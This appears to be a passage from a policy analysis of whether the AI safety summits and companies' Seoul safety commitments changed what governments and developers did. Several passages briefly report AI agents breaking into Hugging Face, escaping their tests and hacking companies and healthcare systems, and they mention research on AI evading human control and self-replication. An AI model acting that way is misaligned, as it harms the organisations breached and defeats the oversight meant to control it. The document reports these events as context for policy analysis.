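Existing interests are nonetheless enough to explain the 2026 Shenzhen understanding. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and Chinese leaders want firm control over their army whatever technology it uses. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the probability that the Lima statement influenced the understanding starts at 0.2. Suppose also that an agreement of this kind had a 0.6 chance of appearing if Lima mattered and 0.5 if it did not, and that the chance of neither side mentioning Lima was 0.7 if it mattered and 0.9 if it did not. The agreement then raises the probability slightly, and the silence about Lima lowers it slightly more, to 0.19. Someone who thinks Trump would never credit Biden would raise the 0.7, which would leave the estimate slightly above 0.2.

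A written text would be much more informative. As of November, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A published statement there that repeated the Lima sentence and added major conventional operations would greatly strengthen the case that a norm had survived a change of president, particularly if both governments used the same words. If they published guardrails that dealt only with hackers and runaway agents, the military understanding would still rest on one interview.

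## The summit hosts

Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the AI summits, while the United States and China have not. Each host drafted much of the text, chose the guests and took the credit. On the entrapment account, hosts should be the easiest governments to hold to their words, because they want to be seen as leaders on AI safety and critics can quote the declarations they helped write. If the declarations didn't constrain the hosts, they are unlikely to have constrained governments that only signed them.

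### What Britain had decided before Bletchley

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a global summit in London to a House of Lords committee that proposed one in 2018. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that Britain could lead such a meeting. Sunak announced the summit the next month.

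The money for the AI Safety Institute also came before the declaration. In the spring of 2023 Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce whose main job was to secure Britain's own supply of advanced models. In June he put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge and turned the taskforce towards safety, and in November it became the institute. Preparing for the summit may have changed what the money was for, however.

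Sunak had no plan to regulate the companies. In a speech days before the summit he said, "We should not rely on them marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". A week after the summit, the government told Parliament that participants had made "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested" before and after release (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The agreement was separate from the declaration and more specific, so critics could make more use of it.

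### The critic who became the minister

Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, immediately used the summit against Sunak, its host. He said it was "not good enough" for Sunak to decline to act after telling the public that AI could endanger national security. This is rhetorical action much as Schimmelfennig described it, because Kyle accepted Sunak's warning and demanded the policy that seemed to follow from it. In February 2024 the government conceded that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but said that existing regulators could manage for now.

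Kyle's party then made a much firmer promise than any at Bletchley. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, Kyle became technology secretary, and the government's first legislative programme referred to "appropriate legislation" without committing to a bill in that session. Officials were drafting a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. It never reached Parliament. The programme of May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

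Ritchie and colleagues suggested that the government feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle said that ministers needed "a sense of humility" with companies that outspent the British state on innovation. By January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, was promising to "test AI long before we regulate". Labour's pledge had carried no risk in opposition, but keeping it in government could drive away investment, and the party dropped it. Sunak had avoided making the same pledge.

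### Why Britain refused to sign in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Britain explained its refusal to sign. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to say what ministers disagreed with in the text. When a peer asked about the refusal in July, Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the explanation almost word for word.

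Taken at face value, Britain was defending Bletchley by complaining that the Paris declaration was too weak. The Law Gazette noted that the United States had apparently refused to sign for the opposite reason. Downing Street denied any link to the American decision, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

Britain's later choices make the explanation hard to believe. A year afterwards it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was weaker still, but it was not among the first signatories of the much firmer Call for Control. Britain and the United States made the same choice on all six of the main texts. The first three matches are weak evidence, because most American allies signed at Bletchley and Seoul. But nearly all of those allies signed in Paris without the United States, and several signed the September call without it. A wish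 to stay close to Washington explains the British record better than the strength of each text does.

The refusal drew some criticism at home. The fact-checking charity Full Fact titled its statement *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons thought that some would see the decision as weakening Britain's claim to set the standard for safe AI, but suspected that the government was signalling to markets and trade partners more than changing policy. Three days after refusing to sign, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues thought the government might have wanted to match the language of its American allies, and judged that the institute's fundamental objectives had not changed.

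### Who quoted Bletchley, and what they were told

| Date | Critic | What they quoted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Peter Kyle, for the opposition | Sunak's own warnings | Binding rules in time, but not yet |
| May 2024 | The Commons science and technology committee | The Bletchley agreement on testing | None before the July election |
| Late 2025 | MPs of several parties | Bletchley, "homework", Labour's manifesto | The government was balancing growth and safety |
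| Spring 2026 | A columnist in Computer Weekly | The 2024 legislative programme | Another programme without an AI bill |
| September 2026 | Peers | Labour's promise of legislation | No "bill for the sake of doing a bill" |

The committee made the most precise charge. According to WiredGov, it said that some developers had refused to give the new institute access to their models before release, "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley, and it asked the next government to name them and publish their excuses. But the charge was against the companies, and the British government could accept it in full without acting, because it had never promised to compel them to give access.

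In the late 2025 debate, recorded by Westminster Brief, the MP Shockat Adam reminded ministers that Britain had hosted the first summit and that Sunak had ruled out letting companies mark their own homework. He also argued that the institute's new name narrowed its work and created "a false sense of security". Another MP warned that the later summits seemed to put growth first and asked Britain to convene a new one on safety. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, quoted Labour's manifesto and accused the government of repeatedly delaying the law it had promised, though his own party had declined to legislate while in office. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began his reply by talking about investment, growth zones and support for British companies.

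The government gave a better answer to the complaint about the name in January 2026, when Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the House of Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that one of its priorities was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control. She also mentioned £15 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human values, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Britain had thus kept working on a risk raised at Seoul that the American centre had left off its priorities. But Lloyd would not say whether a law was coming.

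These exchanges look more like audience costs than entrapment. The people who quoted the declaration were British MPs, peers and campaigners, and no foreign government seems to have confronted Britain publicly over Bletchley. The critics also turned more readily to the manifesto, a specific promise to voters, than to the declaration. They forced ministers to explain themselves, which a promise without any consequences would not have done, but for nearly three years they got no law.

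### Britain after the break-ins

Ministers began to act in October 2026, three years after Bletchley and three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though at first they seemed unlikely to. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported Narayan's claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law stood in the way. John Buyers, a lawyer, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A company that trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but nobody has forbidden it to train. Narayan had accepted the critics' aim and claimed to have met it already, a common way of avoiding a demand without rejecting the principle.

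On 12 October he changed his tone, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who saw no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

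If Smith is right, the British government was asking for powers over American companies that it had spent two years trying not to offend. A reversal that put its own interests at risk would be the strongest kind of evidence that a declaration had influenced it. But Narayan justified his plans by pointing to a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems and other attacks by AI agents, and the timing fits those incidents far better than it fits Bletchley. The summit most likely contributed indirectly. When Britain wanted a body able to test models, it already had one, and the summit had helped to turn that body towards safety.

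The new powers were still unfinished in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute still depended on companies' cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to models before release. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko had proposed giving the institute statutory powers, while the government resisted calls for a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

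Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a "new global code" on AI. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in the same year. Petrova's idea of enticement fits this case better than entrapment does, because a government that enjoys leading on a subject may accept some limits to keep doing so. Critics will have more influence on Burnham before the G20 summit than they had on Starmer after Bletchley, because Burnham needs other governments to believe that Britain would follow its own code.

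### South Korea's law

South Korea is the only one of the four hosts that has passed a general AI law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The timing alone does not show that the summit led to the law.

Korean legislators had been proposing AI laws since 2020. In February 2023, before Britain announced the Bletchley summit, a parliamentary subcommittee approved a text that merged seven of the bills. That text lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, days after the Seoul summit, so hosting the summit didn't get the old Assembly to pass it. The new Assembly merged 19 bills and passed the result less than two weeks after impeaching Yoon Suk Yeol, who had hosted the summit as president. His wish for credit can't explain the vote. Politicians in both main parties wanted a law that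 would support the industry and reassure the public, and the law's official title puts the development of AI before the establishment of trust.

The summit's influence is more plausible in particular clauses. The Act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and it gives a legal basis to the AI safety institute that Yoon had promised at the summit. The 2023 text had concentrated on risky uses of AI, such as in medicine and hiring. But the government set the threshold for large models at 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order, and the European Union had already written a similar kind of threshold into its own law. Korean drafters could have borrowed the idea from either source even if Korea had not hosted the summit.

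The duties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that would lose millions by delaying a model has little to fear from these fines. The Seoul summit probably affected the timing of the safety institute and perhaps how much attention legislators gave the largest models, but the rest of the law would very likely exist without it.

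### How France and India changed the subject

Hosts can also escape earlier promises because they set the next summit's agenda. France had signed the Seoul ministers' statement, in which the signatories hoped for threshold proposals before the Paris summit. As host of that summit, France dropped "safety" from the event's name and divided the programme into public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The BBC reported that governments discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time. Severe risks became part of one theme among five, and France did not have to break any promise to arrange this.

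French policy had been moving toward lighter regulation since Bletchley. In November 2023, less than three weeks after signing that declaration, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for general-purpose models in the EU's AI law, and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. France had its own leading developer, Mistral, to protect. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. DW reported that in his closing address he favoured cutting red tape, but said some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI. Nobody at the summit seems to have cited the Bletchley Declaration's warning against him.

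Then in November 2026 Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety, which is worded more firmly than any of the summit texts. France had the same leader and the same AI company as in 2025, so neither explains the change. Since then, AI agents had broken out of their tests, and other governments had taken the lead with the September call, which France had not signed. Macron may have wanted the lead back. In both years he chose the subject that suited the moment, and Bletchley did little to constrain his choice.

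India had less to disown, since it had signed the early texts as a guest. It co-chaired the Paris summit, then renamed the next one the AI Impact Summit and focused it on development, access and inclusion. These are reasonable priorities for a country with few frontier developers and hundreds of millions of people who could benefit from cheap AI services. Three months before the summit, the Indian government published guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures and proposed no general AI law. The New Delhi declaration closely resembled this domestic policy. Here the host's policy shaped the text, which is a simple case of the selection effect.

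### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

A change of host can leave nobody responsible for following up on a promise, as happened with the Seoul ministers' promise on severe risk. Britain and South Korea chaired the meeting that set the deadline, and France chaired the one at which it fell due.

In July 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI. In November the British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research group, held a conference in California on the frameworks in which companies set their own thresholds. By then the job of setting thresholds had largely passed from governments to developers, who can raise a threshold when a rival gets ahead.

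No group of governments appears to have published joint proposals by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, or since. Later declarations omitted the thresholds or left them undefined. On 18 November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul, the British committee listed ten gaps in the country's own framework, the first being that it did not define acceptable harm or risk thresholds.

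Signatories hardly complained to one another in public about the missed deadline, as the cheap-talk account predicts. Setting thresholds is difficult, and the ministers had called the deadline an ambition, so they might have needed more time even if they were trying to meet it. But governments that felt bound by the aim would normally have announced a delay, published a partial draft or set a new date.

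### The network of institutes

Governments did keep their other Seoul promise, to build a network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Two months earlier, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* had listed Germany and Italy among the founders. The paper proposed that the network run tests, then agree safeguards through the summits, then monitor compliance and eventually help to inspect data centres.

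The network has stayed at the first of those steps. In its first joint exercise, members tested one of Meta's openly available Llama models and compared results, partly to see how much small differences in method changed the scores. In 2025 members tested models in ten languages and then AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. These exercises help scientists agree on methods, but no government has to act on the findings.

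The most important joint tests took place outside the network. In late 2024 the British and American institutes together tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They worked under a bilateral agreement reached in April 2024, seven weeks before the Seoul declaration, so the two governments would probably have run these tests without the declaration.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped both "safety" and "institutes", after the British and American bodies had dropped "safety" from theirs. Lloyd told the Lords in January that the network still had ten members. It had not grown in fourteen months, although far more governments had endorsed international cooperation on AI at each summit.

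The network's members have no duty to give one another access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining American frontier models, even the British institute, which coordinates the network. In October 2026 Narayan announced that the institute had resumed its tests, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He presented this as good news, and there is no public sign that Britain cited Bletchley or Seoul to regain access. The network does not strongly bind a state that can stop the testing at will without explaining itself to the other members.

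### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is a scientific report. The governments there asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a summary of research on advanced AI and its risks. He published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit, a full one in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, counted contributions from 33 countries to the first full edition, which the British institute published.

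The project has survived two changes of prime minister in Britain. On 29 January 2025 Kyle (2025) sent a copy of the report to the chair of the Commons science committee, though his covering letter began with a plan to accelerate growth. Without the Bletchley summit there would probably be no such report, or at least none that so many governments had agreed to support, and in that sense the summit did change what states did.

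But they gave up very little. A government can nominate an expert, pay part of a small secretariat and welcome the result without restricting any company. The report summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments, so its findings oblige no one to act. In January 2025 it recorded that experts disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that some feared "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Governments received the report twelve days before the deadline for the Seoul thresholds and let the deadline pass.

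Climate policy gives a rough idea of what such a report might do over a longer period. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and its first assessment in 1990 gave negotiators of the 1992 climate convention a common account of the science. Global emissions still kept rising. A shared account of a danger makes it harder for a government to use doubt about the facts as an excuse, but the government can still dispute who should pay.

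The AI report has served this purpose for campaigners. Scholefield and colleagues rely on it as evidence of AI's dangers and of the weakness of current safety tests, and propose a treaty under which an international network of institutes could halt the development of a model. Governments have been more selective. The United States supported the first full edition but, Bengio confirmed, withheld its support from the second. It suffered no evident penalty and was a signatory at New Delhi later the same month. A government's decision to delay a model or pass a law would be evidence that the report constrains states if internal papers gave its findings as a reason, particularly if the government's own companies had opposed the step.

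## From company commitments to law

Statements made at summits might also bind states indirectly. Companies make a promise at a summit, enough of them keep it that people come to expect this, and legislators then write the promise into law. A government that had endorsed only vague language would then have a law that its successors could not repeal without a vote. The best test of this route is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit.

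### What the companies promised

The company commitments are separate from the two texts that governments endorsed at Seoul, and much firmer than them. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

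All the companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs on how the companies should manage those risks. They promised in paragraph II to set thresholds above which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and in paragraph IV "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

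On the scale used for the summit texts, the companies' promise to publish a framework scores 3 for obligation and 3 for precision, higher than any promise governments made at the summits. It scores 0 for delegation because no official body checks whether companies keep it, though anyone can look for the framework on a company's website.

Only companies made these promises, although the UK government told the press that it and South Korea had "secured" them. One paragraph said companies should align their thresholds with international agreements to which their home governments were party, but governments never agreed on any thresholds, so that part of the paragraph had nothing to apply to.

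### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. Google DeepMind dates its policy to four days before the summit opened, so the summit may have hurried it along. But these three companies were mostly promising what they already did, so the other thirteen are a better test of whether the commitments changed what companies do.

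In early 2025, around the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published policies. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, though xAI's was a draft. Seven of the thirteen companies without a detailed policy in May 2024 had now produced one, and several, including Meta and Amazon, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, so this is one of the clearest cases of a summit text changing behavior. However, from August 2025 the EU's AI Act would have required some of these companies to document how they managed severe risks anyway. For them, the Seoul commitments probably brought the work forward and made more of it public.

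By December 2025, METR had added only Nvidia's policy to its list, which then covered twelve of the twenty signatories. Of the other eight, Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, counted all eight as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

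The closest Chinese equivalent came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had never signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. DeepSeek, which hadn't signed either, reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but did not publish the results. Some Chinese developers were evidently working on severe risks, so the missing frameworks are better evidence about the effect of the Seoul commitments than about Chinese interest in safety.

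Publishing a document is also the easiest part of the commitments. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which policies had capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had all three. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter, announcing nine days after the deadline that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, had not met every part of the promise.

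*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These are demanding standards for a young industry, and the scores reflect what companies had written, not what they did. But a policy combining the best practice from each company would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have done much better using methods their competitors had already adopted. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development.

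Companies had kept their earlier promises to the White House just as unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, at 66 percent or higher, while the ten other companies averaged about 41 percent. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also published Seoul frameworks. Large companies have more staff to write such documents and face more criticism if they don't, so their record doesn't reliably predict what smaller developers will do.

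### The letter to Google

Critics tried to hold Google to its safety commitments after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free, but published nothing about its safety tests, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. On 3 April a Google executive said the company had not published a safety report because the release was "experimental". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported critics' view that Google had violated its promises at both Seoul and the White House. Google published a short report 22 days after the release and a longer one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

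The British government was asked about this in Parliament in July. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework but didn't say whether the company had kept its promise.

On 29 August PauseAI published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. It lists 63 signatories from Westminster and the devolved legislatures, though the press counted 60. The signatories argued that Google had breached paragraph VIII, and that calling a public release "experimental" did not excuse the breach. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups had tested each model, and when.

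Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it. Companies are supposed to disclose this kind of information under Paragraph VIII, but in April Google had declined to tell Fortune whether the institute had taken part in the testing.

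This looks like a small, partial case of rhetorical entrapment. Google disputed whether the commitments covered an experimental release but never claimed that they didn't matter, and it later gave some of the information its critics wanted. Its later conduct is harder to attribute to the letter. In November 2025 it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in the same month as the model. The report included results from outside tests but did not name the testers in its account of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In December, Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025) named the same three testers for Gemini 3 and announced joint research with the institute, but did not mention the letter.

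Google may have become more open because of the EU's rules, which had taken effect four weeks before the letter. It had signed the accompanying code of practice, which requires companies to report on their models' risks. The improvement was also not steady. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had published only a quick summary of the framework tests.

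PauseAI told TIME that it picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, still had no safety report weeks later, but a company in California has less reason to answer British politicians. No government joined the complaint against Google, so whatever consequences there were fell only on the companies that ignored the commitments and not on the governments that let them.

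### Which promises became law

Legislators have since made several of these promises compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice the EU published in July 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a third state law, SB 315.

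The table compares the main Seoul promises with the EU code and the California law.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by the Paris summit | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish one |
| Thresholds | Define when severe risks become intolerable | Define measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached | Describe thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
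| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable | No duty to stop |
| Outside testers | Explain how, if at all, they take part | Use independent testers, with exceptions | Say how far they took part |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the reasons | Record how and why it changed | Publish the reasons within 30 days |
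| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report the worst within two days | Report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both legal texts are stricter than the Seoul commitments on incidents and penalties, and they also cover thresholds and outside testers. The California law requires large developers to publish their assessments when they release a new frontier model, so under that law Google could not easily have waited three weeks to publish its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stelling and colleagues noted, however, that it remains unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

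The strongest Seoul promise, to stop if a model is too dangerous, did not become American law. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor then negotiated a rewrite that removed the ban. Zhang and colleagues described the resulting law as nearly identical to California's, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and 72 hours to report an incident.

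### Where the legislators got their ideas

The resemblance between the Seoul commitments and these laws doesn't prove that the commitments led to the laws, because both could have come from the companies' earlier policies. Anthropic developed the first such policy with METR and published it in September 2023. METR soon proposed that other developers write their own. Ritchie and colleagues observed that the Seoul commitments drew on the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legislators could have modeled their laws directly on those policies.

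The dates also weaken the case that the Seoul commitments led to these laws. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's duties for the most capable models in December 2023, and EU ministers gave the act final approval on the day the companies' commitments were announced. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53, the next year.

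The wording of the laws is also closer to the early company policies than to the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable", whereas the laws emphasise what a model can do, as the early policies did. The EU code's requirement for a tier that the model has not reached is similar to those policies too, because they were meant to prepare for abilities that models did not yet have.

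The Seoul commitments probably mattered more for how common the frameworks became. California's legislators stated in SB 53's opening findings that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice. This was easier to say of twelve companies than of three, and the Seoul deadline accounted for most of the increase. The EU code's drafters also worked after Seoul, and the AI Act required them to take account of "international approaches".

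This influence depends on two uncertain steps. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the Seoul commitments caused most of the later frameworks and, if they did, a 0.3 chance that the number of frameworks changed what some legislature passed. Then the chance that Seoul changed a law in this way is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. These numbers are illustrative. A committee report or sponsor's memo that cited Seoul as a reason for a clause would raise the 0.3 considerably.

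One recent statement points the other way. On 3 September 2026, five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree jointly on limits to the pace of development and let third parties verify them. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cites that summer's reports of AI agents hacking companies but does not mention Seoul. Several of these companies had promised in paragraph IV to stop if they could not control the risks, so quoting that promise would have been an obvious way to press them. The sponsors may not have known of it, or may have thought it worthless by then.

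### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems: a company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that continue. Semafor's report at the time, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

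In paragraph IV, the companies made no exception for competition. But the commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether dropping the pause changed how it would meet the commitment or abandoned the commitment. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which companies accept a little more risk each time and never reach a point where they must stop.

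Anthropic's reasoning matches the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic had written the first such policy and scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, so it was one of the companies most likely to keep a promise that hurt its business. Other developers had already given themselves room to retreat. Stelling and colleagues had found that several measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. This is one company's decision, and the public could see it only because Anthropic had published both versions.

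California's law was already in force and did not prevent the change. It requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can rewrite it if it explains why. California can therefore enforce a promise to pause only while the company leaves it in the framework. The EU code is stricter, since signatories agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but each company proposes its own test of what is acceptable. A law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would remove much of the competitive reason for dropping the promise, at least among the companies it covered.

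### Laws from governments that did not sign

The federal government endorsed the Seoul declaration, but California, New York and Illinois did not. The federal government has passed no law comparable to theirs, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Zhang and colleagues noted that such an order generally can't override state laws without an act of Congress. The state laws may show that an idea spread from companies to state legislators, but they are not evidence that the declarations constrained the federal government.

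The European Union is the signatory most likely to have been bound this way, because it endorsed the Seoul texts and now has enforceable rules on the same subjects. But it had settled the main duties before the summit, so Seoul could have influenced only the details of the code.

Britain had helped to obtain the companies' promises, so it had more reason than any other government to turn them into law. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department about mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). By then, according to Politico, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give the British institute access to models before release had not done so. The government was citing new voluntary promises to answer doubts raised by how companies had treated earlier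 ones. The commitments may therefore have delayed a law in Britain by giving ministers an alternative to point to.
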